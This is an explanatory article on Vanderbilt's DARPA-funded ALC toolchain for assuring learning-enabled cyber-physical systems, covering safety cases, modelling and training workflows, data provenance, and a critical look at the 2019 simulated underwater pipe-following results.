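# The Vanderbilt ALC toolchain and its autonomous underwater vehicle demonstrations

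## What was the ALC toolchain meant to solve?

The ALC toolchain is a set of software tools for building machines that contain neural networks and for arguing that those machines are safe. ALC stands for Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems. Researchers at Vanderbilt University began developing the toolchain in 2018 with money from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. They tried it mainly on simulated underwater vehicles.

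A cyber-physical system (CPS), such as an autopilot or a self-steering submersible, uses software to sense and control a physical process. Engineers have long written such software by hand, but this is hard when the machine has to interpret camera images or operate in surroundings that nobody could describe in advance. For these tasks, engineers increasingly train a component on data instead, producing a learning-enabled component (LEC). *Assured Autonomy*, DARPA's page on the program that funded the work, defines an LEC as any component whose behaviour comes from "background knowledge" that it acquires and updates through a learning process. This includes image classifiers, control policies learned by trial and error, and learned models of how a vehicle moves. In the Vanderbilt work, an LEC is usually a neural network.

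### A network that follows a pipe

Vanderbilt's early papers repeatedly use the example of an underwater vehicle that has to follow a pipeline along the seafloor using a forward-looking camera. *CPS Design with Learning-Enabled Components* (Hartsell, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2019) describes a version in which a neural network computes a heading, the direction the vehicle should point, from the camera image. An ordinary feedback controller then turns the heading into commands for the fins and propeller.

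The network learned to steer from examples, without hand-written rules for recognising a pipe. The team first ran a conventional steering algorithm in a simulator, where software can read the pipe's true position directly, and recorded the camera images along with the headings the algorithm chose. They then trained the network to produce headings close to the algorithm's from the images alone. The network is useful because the pipe's true position can't be read directly at sea.

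Older methods of showing that a vehicle like this is safe rely on tracing. An engineer writes a requirement (the vehicle shall turn toward the pipe when the pipe drifts to the edge of the picture), then identifies the lines of code that implement it and the tests that exercise those lines. A reviewer with doubts can read the code. Hartsell and colleagues write that regulators often want prescribed procedures and a documented history of development, and cite DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, as an example.

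The trained network has no lines of code that a reviewer can check against the requirement to turn toward pipes. If it meets that requirement, it does so through the combined effect of all its weights, and a reviewer learns nothing about this behavior by inspecting them one by one. Because the weights were learned from data, the reviewer has to ask where the training images came from, what they leave out, and which earlier network the training started from. Hartsell and colleagues write that the quality of a learning-enabled component (LEC) depends on the history and quality of its training data, and that tracking this history by hand is slow and error-prone.

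A harder problem remains even with good records, because the training set is finite and the vehicle may meet a situation outside it. The network will still output a heading, possibly a bad one, and the rest of the vehicle may not detect the error. Hartsell, Mahadevan and colleagues (2019), in *Model-Based Design for CPS with Learning-Enabled Components*, call this a fundamental problem with LECs. Steering errors can also compound. A slightly wrong heading can take the vehicle to a position where the pipe looks unlike anything in the training images, and the next heading may be worse. Low error on stored test images is therefore weaker evidence than it seems of how the network will perform on a moving vehicle.

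One way to show that an autonomous vehicle is safe is to test the whole vehicle until it proves as safe as the human-operated system it replaces. Shephard Media's *Assured Autonomy programme launched* reports that this approach, known as equivalent levels of safety, had not worked in practice because it takes a prohibitive number of trials. DARPA also objected that existing standards were written mainly for systems with a person in the loop, and that current approaches assume a system stops learning once it is in service.

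Aviation regulators and manufacturers found the same gap, and their work to close it has continued since the Vanderbilt project ended. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* analyzes how and why engineers cannot rely on existing aerospace standards for AI. The joint committee behind it was formed in 2019 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025) and has since been drafting a standard for aircraft equipment that contains machine learning. The draft was open for comment in August 2025 (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). The committee then aimed to publish in June 2026, but the working group page of EUROCAE, the European body, gives a target of 31 December 2026.

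### Writing the argument down

Instead of checking code against a rulebook, engineers can set out the full argument for believing that a system is safe. This is called a safety case, which is one kind of assurance case. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines an assurance case as a reasoned argument, backed by a body of evidence, that a system will operate as intended for a defined application in a defined environment. Because the definition specifies the environment, a case for a vehicle that follows a pipe in clear water over a flat seabed does not cover the same vehicle in a muddy estuary.

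The idea is older than machine learning, and the UK Ministry of Defence has long accepted such cases. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a way of drawing them as a tree. Claims appear as goals, each goal splits into smaller goals, and the branches should end in solutions, which is the notation's word for evidence. Hartsell and colleagues drew one for the pipe follower. Four of its nodes, slightly reworded, are enough to show how it works:

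- Goal 1: the vehicle avoids collision with the pipeline at all times.
- Goal 2, supporting Goal 1: the neural network that plans the path puts out a safe heading.
- Goal 3, supporting Goal 1: the developers have identified the possible dangerous behaviours and mitigated them.
- Solution 1, supporting Goal 2: a statistical analysis of data from system tests.

The argument runs from the bottom up. The test statistics support the claim that the headings are safe, and safe headings together with mitigated dangers support the claim that the vehicle will not hit the pipe. In this simplified version, Goal 3 has nothing beneath it, so the argument is visibly unfinished. The finished branch is also weak, though less obviously. Goal 1 contains the words "at all times", but statistics from a set of simulated runs can at best support a failure rate under the conditions of those runs. GSN has other node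 types for recording such weaknesses. An assumption node records what the author took for granted, and a strategy node explains why the smaller goals add up to the larger one. These nodes help a reviewer find the weak step, but someone still has to supply the missing evidence.

The full safety case for the pipe follower had about 100 blocks. Its primary goal was avoiding collisions, but the vehicle also had to keep the pipe in the camera's view while maintaining a set minimum speed. The second requirement matters because a vehicle could avoid collisions by never moving. Vanderbilt University's project website, *Assurance-based Learning-Enabled CPS*, describes the project's task as proving that a system is both safe (it does no harm) and live (it accomplishes its goals).

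### DARPA's program and Vanderbilt's part in it

In August 2017, DARPA asked industry for proposals for its Assured Autonomy program (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *DARPA asks industry to improve machine autonomy for safety-critical aircraft applications*, 2017). The program's goal was continual assurance, by which DARPA means that developers provisionally assure a system's safety and correct function at design time, then monitor, update and re-evaluate that assurance in operation as the system and its environment change. Events at sea can therefore overturn the assurance argument that engineers finish before launch.

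To keep the research tied to real machines, DARPA set challenge problems on air, land and underwater vehicles. The first phase ran for 18 months, and DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) highlights one success on each type of vehicle.

In the air problem, teams from the University of California, Berkeley, Collins Aerospace and SGT worked with Boeing on an aircraft taxiing along an airfield. During a live exercise, their software detected an obstacle and routed the aircraft around it. When the camera feed became noisy or obscured, the software stopped the aircraft until it could continue safely. On land, HRL Laboratories worked with the US Army on a Polaris MRZR, a light military vehicle. A learned component sorted laser scanner points into ground and everything else so the vehicle could find obstacles in its path. Under water, teams from Vanderbilt and the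 University of Pennsylvania worked with Northrop Grumman on a vehicle that had to inspect infrastructure on the seafloor, following a set path without an earlier map of the area.

DARPA reports that the underwater vehicle needed significantly less time and energy for the test mission, without giving figures, and that one mission did what would typically take several. These are benefits of using a learned component rather than of assuring its safety. For the aircraft, DARPA describes assurance software catching a fault and triggering a safe response, but it describes no comparable episode for the underwater vehicle. The program manager, Sandeep Neema, said important work remained before the technologies in all three demonstrations would be eligible for real-world deployment. He said the second phase would work on scalability, coverage of hazard scenarios, robustness to environmental change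 and better responses to contingencies.

Underwater vehicles were a sensible application for the toolchain. Neema pointed to their long missions in harsh conditions and their poor navigation, sensing and communications. When communications are poor, an operator can't reliably take over if the vehicle's neural network goes wrong.

Vanderbilt's share of the program ran from April 2018 to April 2022 with $7.4 million in funding, according to the university's project summary, *Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems (ALC)*. Gabor Karsai led the project. The summary lists Xenofon Koutsoukos, Taylor Johnson, Janos Sztipanovits and Abhishek Dubey as co-leads, and the project website also lists Theodore Bapty.

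In *Assessing Robustness and Resilience of AI*, Karsai divides the work into three strands: verification, assurance and toolchain. Verification means mathematically proving properties of a component or a whole system. A typical result is that a network's output will stay within certain bounds as long as its input stays within given limits. For the pipe follower, this might mean that a small change in an image's brightness can't change the heading by more than a few degrees.

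Assurance covers two activities, which the project documents do not always distinguish. One is building the safety argument and continuing to evaluate it. The other is assurance monitoring, in which software on the vehicle compares each new input with the training data and calculates how much to trust the network's output. The toolchain strand was meant to combine both activities with system modelling, data collection, training and testing in one engineering environment.

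Vanderbilt University's longer project page lists measures of success for the toolchain. Verification should handle networks as large as VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and finish within an acceptable time, for example under 60 minutes at design time. Monitors should rarely miss a real problem or raise a false alarm. The toolchain should offer developers something new, and skilled engineers should find it usable. These targets are reasonable, but each applies to only one strand of the work, so a team could meet them all and still have a proof about a property that the safety argument never uses.

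The project's stated aim was larger than building three good tools. Karsai's slides quote its vision of "a new design flow that extends from design-time to operation time", with a dynamic assurance argument that stays in use while the vehicle runs. The longer project page also credits the toolchain with "end-to-end support", from training a network to constructing the argument, though supporting every step is weaker than providing assurance across all of them.

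### The links from requirement to running vehicle

End-to-end assurance needs an unbroken chain of reasons. Hartsell, Mahadevan and colleagues list the usual design steps in *Workflow Automation for Cyber Physical System Development Processes*. Engineers model requirements and components, turn the specification into an architecture and then an implementation, check each stage against the one before, and finally assess whether the whole system is safe. The chain has nine links once it includes the steps a learned component needs and the monitoring in operation that DARPA demanded.

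1. Hazard to requirement. Someone has named what can go wrong, such as striking the pipe, and has written a requirement precise enough to test, including the water and seabed for which it holds.
2. Requirement to component. The system model shows which parts of the vehicle have to meet the requirement.
3. Requirement to data. The training images cover the conditions that the requirement names.
4. Data to network. A record ties this exact network to the data, settings and earlier networks that produced it.
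5. Network to evidence. Tests or proofs on that same network bear on the property that the requirement asks for.
6. Component to vehicle. There is reason to believe that acceptable headings, once they have passed through the controller and the physics of the vehicle, keep it off the pipe.
7. Evidence to argument. Every claim in the assurance case ends in evidence, and the assumptions are on the page.
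8. Test to deployment. The vehicle carries the software that the team tested, and the simulator resembled the sea closely enough for the results to carry over.
9. Operation to argument. Monitors check whether the assumptions still hold while the vehicle runs, and when one fails the vehicle has a safe action left to take.

The last link requires a second, less obvious piece of work. Hartsell and colleagues propose that a separate safety controller take over when a monitor signals low confidence, for example by slowing the vehicle down. They insist that engineers design and verify this controller independently. Otherwise, the argument for the network depends on a fallback that has no supporting argument of its own.

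Record-keeping can secure some of the nine. A database can link a network to its training images and confirm that the file on the vehicle is the one that was tested, but it cannot determine whether those images include enough silt. If they don't, and the vehicle enters a cloud of silt, its safety depends on whether the monitor reacts and what the vehicle does next, even if the records are perfect and the proofs are valid for the inputs they covered.

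## How does the toolchain get from a system model to a trained network?

An engineer using the toolchain starts by drawing the vehicle as a diagram and, after several more diagrams, ends with a file of trained network weights. The engineer draws the diagrams in WebGME, a browser-based modelling environment that lets several people edit one model at the same time. WebGME has no built-in blocks for submarines or neural networks, so its users first define a modelling language, which sets what kinds of block can exist and how they can connect, and then build models in that language. Hartsell and colleagues built their language partly from existing ones, including those of DeepForge, an environment for designing neural networks, and SEAM, their earlier tool for safety arguments, which they had applied to small satellites.

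Simulation and training need more computing power than WebGME provides, so when an engineer runs a model, WebGME sends the job to an execution server, usually one with graphics processors. The server uploads the results to a file store, and only a short description of them returns to the model.

### From blocks to a whole vehicle

The pipe follower's software runs on the Robot Operating System (ROS), which, despite its name, is a framework for passing messages between programs. A program publishes messages under a topic name, and any program that needs them subscribes to that topic. Engineers therefore begin by filling two libraries.

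The message library defines the fields of every message, much as a programmer defines a data structure in C. The component library holds a block for each part of the vehicle. Each block lists the component's input and output ports, and each port has a topic name and a message type from the message library. A block can also contain parameters and a launch file, which lists the programs ROS has to start and their settings. Hartsell and colleagues needed 27 message types and 21 components for the pipe follower.

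The engineer then builds the system architecture model by placing copies of the library blocks in a diagram and connecting their ports. The diagrams follow SysML, a standard graphical modeling language for systems engineering. Ports can carry power or material as well as data, so physical parts can appear in the same model as software. Each copy stays linked to its original in the library, so changing the original updates all the copies at once.

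The pipe follower's controller has four components: a path planner that computes the heading, a feedback controller, and two that translate the result into commands for the propeller and the fins.

The toolchain could generate launch files from a finished architecture to start the whole system. In 2019 it did not generate behavioural code, so people still had to write or train whatever each component did when a message arrived. The project slides *Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Karsai, Koutsoukos and colleagues, describe a later generator that also produces skeleton source code. The skeleton contains the interfaces and the standard code for calling a trained network. Engineers fill in the rest, and the generator keeps their additions when they change the architecture and run it again.

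The generator saves engineers from copying interfaces out of the diagram by hand, a step that tends to introduce mismatches. It does not ensure that a component behaves as its block suggests. The planner's block, for example, specifies only that the planner outputs a heading, so a planner that always output due north would still match the diagram.

### Choosing one version of the planner

Some components have more than one possible implementation. For the path planner there were three:

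- the conventional steering algorithm, which works only in simulation
- the neural network, which sees only camera images
- a simple program that steers through a fixed list of waypoints

An assembly model specifies which implementation to use for each component that has more than one. Only the path planner had more than one, so the architecture had three valid assemblies.

The training method depends on this modest feature because the network learns from the conventional algorithm, and both have to run in the same vehicle at different times. An engineer can record data with the conventional algorithm in place, then switch the assembly to the trained network without changing any other block. If the vehicle then behaves differently on the same pipe in the same simulated water, the change of planner is probably the cause.

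### Experiments and campaigns

An assembly describes a vehicle, and an experiment model adds the rest of what a simulation needs in three blocks. The environment block sets conditions such as terrain and weather, and points to the files that launch the simulator. The mission block sets the objective and its parameters, for example to follow a pipe with the planner in control instead of a joystick. The execution block contains settings such as the time limit, start delay and data storage location.

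Training a network takes many runs, but an experiment produces only one. A campaign block lets the engineer list several values for a parameter, and the toolchain then runs the experiment once for every valid combination. The set of runs is the Cartesian product of the lists, so the number of runs is the product of their lengths.

For the pipe follower, the campaign listed six pipe shapes, each made of two straight sections joined by a bend of a different angle. It ran each shape as drawn and in mirror image, so that the training data would include bends to both sides. It ran each of these cases twice, once with the vehicle keeping as close as possible to the ideal path and once with random noise added, for a total of 24 runs (6 × 2 × 2).

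The noisy runs help keep steering errors from compounding. Runs with perfect steering contain no examples of how to recover from a bad position. By disturbing the vehicle, the team recorded images from off the ideal path, along with the headings that would correct the error.

All 24 runs used a flat, empty seabed in clear water, and the pipe never changed in size or colour. Conditions are easy to add in the model, but each new list of values multiplies the number of runs. Three levels of water clarity and three seabed shapes would turn 24 runs into 216.

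A Cartesian product is also a clumsy way to describe events that depend on one another, such as an obstacle that appears only where the pipe bends. Hartsell and colleagues acknowledge that campaigns are ill-suited to complex scenarios, and in 2019 they were integrating Scenic, a language for specifying scenarios and generating scenes from them. In their 2020 workflow paper, they varied the pipeline's layout and randomized the vehicle's starting position and the obstacles in its path.

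### Training the network

The ROS recorder saves each run as a file of time-stamped messages. A supervised training model then brings together what the training job needs. Its LEC model block defines the network's architecture and the code that formats the data. A training data block points to the data sets, which may come from earlier experiments or be uploaded from elsewhere. A parameter block holds the hyperparameters, which are training settings such as the number of passes through the data. An optional block of Python code runs when training ends.

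The formatting code for the pipe follower was a 33-line Python class that extracted the camera images and the teacher's headings from the recordings and shrank each image from 768 by 492 pixels to the size the network expected. To try a different network, an engineer replaced the architecture definition and ran the model again. The team compared three published architectures this way and got its best results from the smallest, a version of Nvidia's DAVE-2 steering network.

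Reinforcement learning needs a different set-up because the data don't exist until training is under way. The network acts in the simulator and receives a reward based on the result, and training adjusts the network to increase that reward. The training model therefore resembles an experiment model. It has an assembly and a simulated environment, plus an agent block that defines two networks, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how good they are. The 2019 pipe follower did not use reinforcement learning. The vehicle in the 2020 paper used it for a network that steers, and used supervised training for a network that interprets sonar images.

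To test a trained network, the engineer returns to the experiment model, selects the assembly that contains the network and sets a new course. Python code in a post-processing block can then calculate whatever measures the team wants from the run. For the pipe follower, it calculated how far the network's headings strayed from the teacher's. The toolchain shows the results in a Jupyter notebook, an interactive document that mixes code with its output, and engineers can launch and debug runs from the same notebook. The team also used the automatic plots to tune the vehicle's conventional depth control.

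### Joining the steps into a workflow

The toolchain could run each of these models separately, but at first a person had to notice that a simulation had finished, point the training model at the new data, start training, and later pass the trained network on for testing. The 2020 paper introduced a language for drawing this whole sequence as another model.

The basic unit of the language is a job, which represents one step of the workflow and specifies the models to run in it. A job has input ports for results from earlier jobs and output ports for its own. An initializer block uses the inputs to set up the models before they run. Lines between ports show which results each job depends on, and the workflow executor uses these lines to determine the order of the jobs.

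Loops need an extra block, called an iteration block. It contains a Python script that examines the results so far, determines whether to run another round, and changes the models' settings for that round. One kind of line leads from the normal sequence to the iteration block, and another leads from the block back to the job where the next round begins.

The paper's second example is a search for good hyperparameters, and it shows the machinery at work. The network in question labels every pixel of a sonar image as pipeline, seafloor, obstacle and so on. The engineer wants to compare three optimizers, which are rules for adjusting the network's weights, and to train with each for 2, 4, 6 and 8 epochs, an epoch being one pass through the training data. The steps are these:

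1. The engineer draws a single job that contains the supervised training model, and the initializer attaches the labelled sonar images.
2. The executor translates the diagram into a structured text file. Gradle, a program that software developers normally use to build applications, reads the file and works out which tasks to run in which order.
3. An execution server trains the network with the first optimizer for the first number of epochs.
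4. The script in the iteration block writes the next combination into the training model and sends execution back to the training job.
5. After 12 rounds no combination is left, and the workflow stops.

Gradle can't represent a loop because it accepts only task graphs without cycles. To get around this, the team used a separate program that restarts Gradle for each round and passes the results to the next. Each round produced a final loss, which is the network's mean squared error on test data, where lower is better.

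| Epochs | Loss with SGD | Loss with Adam | Loss with RMSProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.057 | 0.057 | 0.147 |
| 4 | 0.996 | 0.032 | 2.485 |
| 6 | 0.951 | 0.022 | 0.010 |
| 8 | 0.904 | 0.011 | 0.010 |

SGD, the oldest of the three methods, had barely improved after eight epochs, while the other two reached a loss of about 0.01. RMSProp had an oddly high loss of 2.485 at four epochs. Hartsell and colleagues suggest that the learning rate, the size of each adjustment, may have been too large, but they didn't test this. Each combination was trained only once, so the table can't show whether the high loss would happen again. Choosing a network for its low loss on the test images also makes that loss a slightly optimistic estimate of how the network will do on new ones.

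Nobody measured how much time the automation saved. An experienced user built the paper's simplest workflow in about 15 minutes, and the other two each took a developer less than an hour. Running them took hours, or possibly days for the simplest one. The paper gives no figure for doing the same work by hand, so the saving can't be calculated. In *Evaluation of ALC Toolchain on Neural Network models and Architectures*, a set of student slides about using the toolchain for a self-driving car, Wang writes that an automated modelling environment "can save a lot of time", but also gives no number.

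The claim is still plausible, because without the executor a server sits idle from the end of one training run until someone notices. With it, an engineer can fix the fault behind a failed job and resume from that point without repeating the jobs that succeeded. But the executor couldn't recover from a fault by itself, so a failure on a Friday evening could still leave the server idle all weekend.

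The third example covers the full path from simulation to tested network. It collects data, runs the hyperparameter search, trains an assurance monitor for the chosen network and evaluates both in the simulated vehicle. An outer loop then adds the test scenarios in which the vehicle did badly to the data collection job and repeats the whole sequence.

This is a sensible way to improve a network, but it moves test scenarios into the training set, so passing those scenarios later is weak evidence that the vehicle can handle new ones. A team that wants evidence for a safety argument has to exclude some scenarios from the retraining loop entirely. The workflow language allows this but doesn't require it.

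The 2020 version of the language had no general branches, so a workflow couldn't take one of two paths depending on a result. One workflow couldn't contain another, and the rounds of a loop had to run one after the other even when they were independent, as the 12 training runs were. In slides for a talk on the paper, Hartsell and colleagues list parallel execution and nested workflows as recent additions, along with a Python program that replaces Gradle.

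Karsai and colleagues describe a fuller version with branches, parallel and sequential loops, filters and joins. A join gathers the results of several jobs into one set, and a filter passes on only some of those results. In the hyperparameter search, a join could collect all 12 networks and a filter could keep the one with the lowest loss. A branch could then send that network to testing, or back for more data if its loss was still too high.

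The workflows did not cover the safety argument. Hartsell and colleagues planned to connect them more closely to the tools for building and evaluating assurance cases, so that engineers would no longer have to update a case by hand after each design change. The talk slides still list verification and assurance among the activities to integrate later.

### Tracing a network back to its data

Retraining a network dozens of times in a loop produces many similar files, which the toolchain tracks in two stores. One of them, WebGME, keeps the models under version control, much as Git does for code. It saves the differences between each version and the one before, and an engineer can return to any earlier version.

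Simulation recordings and trained networks are too large to keep under version control, so the toolchain stores them on a separate file server. For each file, it creates an address containing the file's location and SHA-1 hash, and keeps that address under version control. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents. If even one pixel in a stored image changes, recalculating the hash will almost certainly give a result that doesn't match the original.

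The toolchain records the connections between files in metadata. Whenever an engineer runs a model, it saves a metadata file beside the results, with all the parameters and configuration needed to repeat the run and a reference to every input. The metadata for a trained network contain the address of each data file in the training set. If training continued from an earlier network, they also contain a full copy of that network's metadata, so the record of earlier training stays with the new network.

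Suppose a reviewer wants to know where the pipe follower's DAVE-2 network came from. Hartsell and colleagues describe the records that the toolchain keeps, and the search would go like this:

1. The reviewer opens the metadata of the run that tested the network and finds the reference to the exact network file in use.
2. That network's own metadata give its training settings and the addresses of the recordings from the 24-run campaign.
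3. The reviewer fetches a recording from the file server, calculates its SHA-1 hash and compares it with the hash in the address. A match means that the file is the one the simulator produced.
4. The metadata stored with the recording show how the simulator produced it: the assembly with the conventional planner, the pipe's shape and orientation, and whether the run included noise.

If training had started from an earlier network, the reviewer would trace that network's recordings the same way. A dataset manager in the toolchain displays this lineage, so the reviewer doesn't have to open the files one at a time.

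Repeating a run requires the original version of the vehicle's software as well as the data and settings, because the software changes too. Mahadevan, Hartsell and colleagues' web page for a later version of the toolchain, *ALC Toolchain*, lists a Git server for the components' source code and a registry for Docker images, which package a program with everything it needs to run. With these, an engineer can restore the old software as well as the old data. Even then, a repeated training run may not give identical weights, because training normally involves random choices. This is one reason to keep the original network file.

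Someone can create two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. In 2017, two years before the pipe-following papers, Marc Stevens and colleagues at CWI Amsterdam and Google published *The First Collision for Full SHA-1*, along with two PDF files that demonstrate this. The attack works only for someone who prepares both files. A dishonest supplier of training data could in principle make a clean file and a doctored one with matching hashes, let a reviewer approve the clean one, and then substitute the doctored one without failing the hash comparison.

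SHA-1 is still adequate for detecting accidental damage, because the chance that a corrupted file keeps its old hash is negligible. That was good enough for a research group guarding against its own mix-ups. A safety case that has to withstand tampering needs a stronger hash, such as SHA-256. It also needs some control over who can edit the stored addresses, because anyone who can replace both a file and its address doesn't need to find a collision.

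### What good records leave open

On its project page, Vanderbilt University describes the result as a complete history that lets engineers trace any artifact back to the original data. The design supports that claim for data the toolchain generated, but recordings made elsewhere can be traced only to their upload, unless the person who uploaded them also supplied a history. This would matter more in a real project than it did at Vanderbilt, because footage from an actual seabed would have to be uploaded this way.

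A matching hash also doesn't show that the data were correct when they were recorded. If a simulator bug had shifted every recorded heading by five degrees, the toolchain would have stored the wrong headings, and each later check would have confirmed that they were unaltered.

A reviewer also cannot tell from the records whether the training data are sufficient. The metadata for the 24 runs would show the flat seabed and clear water, but only someone who knows the real site can tell what is missing. The 2019 modelling steps began with messages and components and included no requirements model against which an engineer could compare the training conditions.

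For the later version of the toolchain, Mahadevan and colleagues list models of requirements and hazards that are cross-linked to the architecture, so an engineer can trace a hazard, such as striking the pipe, to the components that have to prevent it. They list no check that the training data cover the conditions named in a requirement. An engineer still has to make that comparison, and a campaign that omits silt will finish without a warning.

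## How well did the first simulated vehicle follow a pipeline?

The best network in the 2019 study typically computed headings within half a degree of the ideal on a pipe that was not in its training data. Hartsell and colleagues measured this on a single simulated pipe with two bends, on a flat and empty seabed. They did not publish how close each network brought the vehicle to the pipe, or whether the pipe ever left the camera's view, although the vehicle's safety goals concern those two things.

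### What the network controlled

The study used Gazebo, a general-purpose robot simulator, with UUV Simulator, an extension that adds underwater vehicles. The team chose the extension's ECA A9, which has one propeller, four fins, a forward-looking camera, and sensors for speed and position. Fins turn a vehicle only while water flows past them, so the A9 can't stop at a bend and turn on the spot. *Fault-Adaptive Autonomy in Systems with Learning-Enabled Components*, a later Vanderbilt study of thruster faults, used the BlueROV2, a small robot whose six thrusters let it turn in place.

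A PID (proportional, integral and derivative) feedback controller compared the planner's heading with the vehicle's current one and calculated a correction from the error's size, accumulated total and rate of change. After the propeller and fins carried out the correction, the camera took another image from the new position, and the cycle began again.

In the version that Hartsell and colleagues described in April 2019, six months before the case study, the network only steered the vehicle left and right. The planner's output had horizontal and vertical parts, but the PID controller discarded the vertical part and held the vehicle at a fixed depth and speed.

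The fixed depth affects what the study could show about the main safety goal, avoiding collision with the pipe. Over a flat seabed, a fixed depth is also a fixed height above the bottom. If that height clears the top of the pipe, the vehicle can't hit the pipe however badly the network steers. Hartsell and colleagues don't discuss this or give the height. If the vehicle did travel above the pipe, a run without a collision was evidence about a conventional depth controller, and the network's real task was to keep the pipe in view.

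### Three networks and one teacher

The data were the camera images from the campaign's 24 runs over six pipe shapes, each image paired with the conventional planner's heading. The team randomly split the data, using 80% for training and 20% for testing.

The team trained three convolutional networks, which pass small filters over an image to detect patterns and combine the results in fully connected layers. Rausch-Net, designed to steer a simulated car, has three convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. DAVE-2, which Nvidia tested in a real car on public roads, has five convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. CaffeNet, a version of the image classifier AlexNet, has five convolutional layers and two fully connected ones. The team changed the last layer of each network to output a single number.

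Each trained network then replaced the planner in the simulated vehicle. The new pipe bent 60 degrees to the left and, a short distance later, 30 degrees to the right.

| Network | Heading error on new pipe (degrees) | Loss on test images | Size on disk (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 0.439 | 0.0018 | 3.0 |
| Rausch-Net | 0.590 | 0.0020 | 308.3 |
| CaffeNet | 3.643 | 0.0453 | 535.1 |

The loss is the mean squared error on the test images. The heading error is the root-mean-square difference between the network's headings and the conventional planner's during the run on the new pipe.

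DAVE-2 did best on both measures, and its file was about a hundredth the size of Rausch-Net's. Hartsell and colleagues point out that a small network suits a vehicle with limited computing power, but they didn't report the speed or power use of any of the three networks.

The two error columns are hard to compare because the loss has no stated unit. If the networks worked in radians, DAVE-2's loss of 0.0018 corresponds to a typical error of 2.4 degrees, and the network was more than five times as accurate on the new pipe as on the test images. If they worked in degrees, the typical error on the test images was only 0.04 degrees, and the network was about ten times worse on the new pipe. Either is possible. The network could have done better on the new pipe because some of the test images came from the noisy runs, where the vehicle was often out of position, and those may have been harder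 than anything on the new pipe.

The unit matters because Hartsell and colleagues warn that training metrics can be a poor guide to how well a network steers. Their table can't show how large the gap between training and steering performance was. Both measures ranked the networks in the same order, but two unrelated measures would rank three networks identically one time in six.

### Why the smallest network did best

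Hartsell and colleagues suggest two reasons for the ranking, though they tested neither. The 24 runs may not have produced enough data to train the two larger networks, and CaffeNet was designed to sort images into categories, which is a different task from computing a heading.

For CaffeNet, a shortage of data was probably not the main cause. A large network with too little data tends to memorise its training images, so it does well on near-copies of them and badly on anything else. The random split almost certainly put near-copies in the test set, because consecutive camera images from one run look much alike. Karsai and colleagues similarly point out that inputs in runtime monitoring are not independent, because they arrive one after another and are correlated in time.

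If the team split the data image by image, as their description suggests, each neighbour of a test image had an 80% chance of being in the training set. The chance that at least one of its two neighbours was in the training set was about 96% (1 − 0.2²).

CaffeNet's loss was 25 times DAVE-2's, whereas a network that had merely memorised its training images should have scored well on such a test. It seems more likely that CaffeNet never fitted its training data, perhaps because the training settings didn't suit it. Hartsell and colleagues don't report the loss on the training images, which would show whether it did.

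Rausch-Net's results fit their explanation better. Its loss on the test images was only about a tenth higher than DAVE-2's, but its heading error on the new pipe was about a third higher, a pattern that mild memorisation would produce. Still, the difference on the new pipe was 0.15 degrees in one run, and training involves chance, so retraining the networks could have reversed their order.

The near-copies also weaken the loss figures as evidence for DAVE-2, since a low loss may show little more than that the network can interpolate between images from the same run. The team could have avoided this by keeping all runs of one pipe shape out of training and using them for testing. One of the six shapes accounts for 4 of the 24 runs, or about 17%, close to the 20% of the data that the team set aside anyway. The test images would then have shown a bend absent from the training data, although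 the straight sections would have looked the same as before.

### Half a degree on one pipe

The run on the new pipe is better evidence than the loss because the shape was unfamiliar and the network was steering, so its mistakes could affect what the camera recorded next. Every training pipe had one bend, whereas the new pipe had two close together, and the vehicle may have reached the second before it had settled after the first. The run is a reasonable check that the network had learned more than six particular shapes, although the new pipe closely resembled the old ones and lay on the same empty seabed.

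A single average can also hide a short, serious error. DAVE-2's 0.439 degrees could come from a constant small wobble, or equally from perfect steering for 99% of the run and an error of 4.4 degrees for the remaining 1%, perhaps in the middle of a bend. In the plot that Hartsell and colleagues published, DAVE-2's heading is noisy but otherwise stays close to the ideal, which suggests a wobble. Such noise is fairly harmless if it is fast enough, because a vehicle can't respond to every jitter and errors to the left and right largely cancel out. A steady bias to one side could do more damage and still give the same score.

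One run is also very weak evidence of how often the vehicle would fail. If it fails with probability *p* on pipes drawn at random from some range, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% confidence limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. After one success the limit is 95%, and the vehicle would need 299 successes in a row to bring it below 1%. Hartsell and colleagues don't claim a failure rate, but a safety argument would need one, and that rate would apply only to the range of pipes tested.

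The team was already building tools for a larger test. In *Model-Based Design for Cyber-Physical Systems with Learning-Enabled Components*, McClellan describes spending a summer with Hartsell connecting the scenario language Scenic to the toolchain and to Gazebo, because a test that varied many features would have needed thousands of runs.

In Scenic, the engineer instead writes a probability distribution for each feature, and a few lines of code can generate thousands of different scenes. McClellan built this to produce training data. The same code could also have generated a test set large enough to estimate a failure rate, because the calculation above also depends on random draws from a stated distribution.

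### From good headings to a safe distance

Heading error measures how closely the network matches the conventional planner it learned from. If the planner cut a corner too close to the pipe, a network with zero error would cut it just as close. A case for the network therefore also needs evidence that the planner kept a safe distance, and Hartsell and colleagues give no figures for that.

The reward in a later pipe-following experiment shows what heading alone leaves out. In *UNav-Sim* (2023), which introduces another underwater simulator, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train a vehicle that also works from camera images. At each step the vehicle received the reward

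*r* = 10 − 2*e*ₚ² − 2*e*ψ

where *e*ₚ is the horizontal distance to the pipe and *e*ψ is the error in heading relative to the pipe's direction. Take the distance in metres. A vehicle moving exactly parallel to the pipe then receives 10 if it is directly above the pipe, but only 2 if it is two metres to one side. Its heading relative to the pipe is perfect in both cases.

Vanderbilt's measure is more sensitive to the vehicle being off course than this comparison suggests. The ideal heading came from a planner designed to follow the pipe, so when the vehicle was two metres off course, that heading should have pointed back towards the pipe, and a network that failed to turn would have produced a heading error.

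The error in degrees doesn't show how many metres the vehicle would drift. A vehicle that held a heading 0.439 degrees off for 100 metres would drift about 0.8 metres sideways, and at CaffeNet's 3.643 degrees it would drift 6.4 metres. In a real run, however, the next image would show the drift, and the network might correct it. The actual distance depends on how the network, the PID controller and the vehicle behave together, so it has to be measured.

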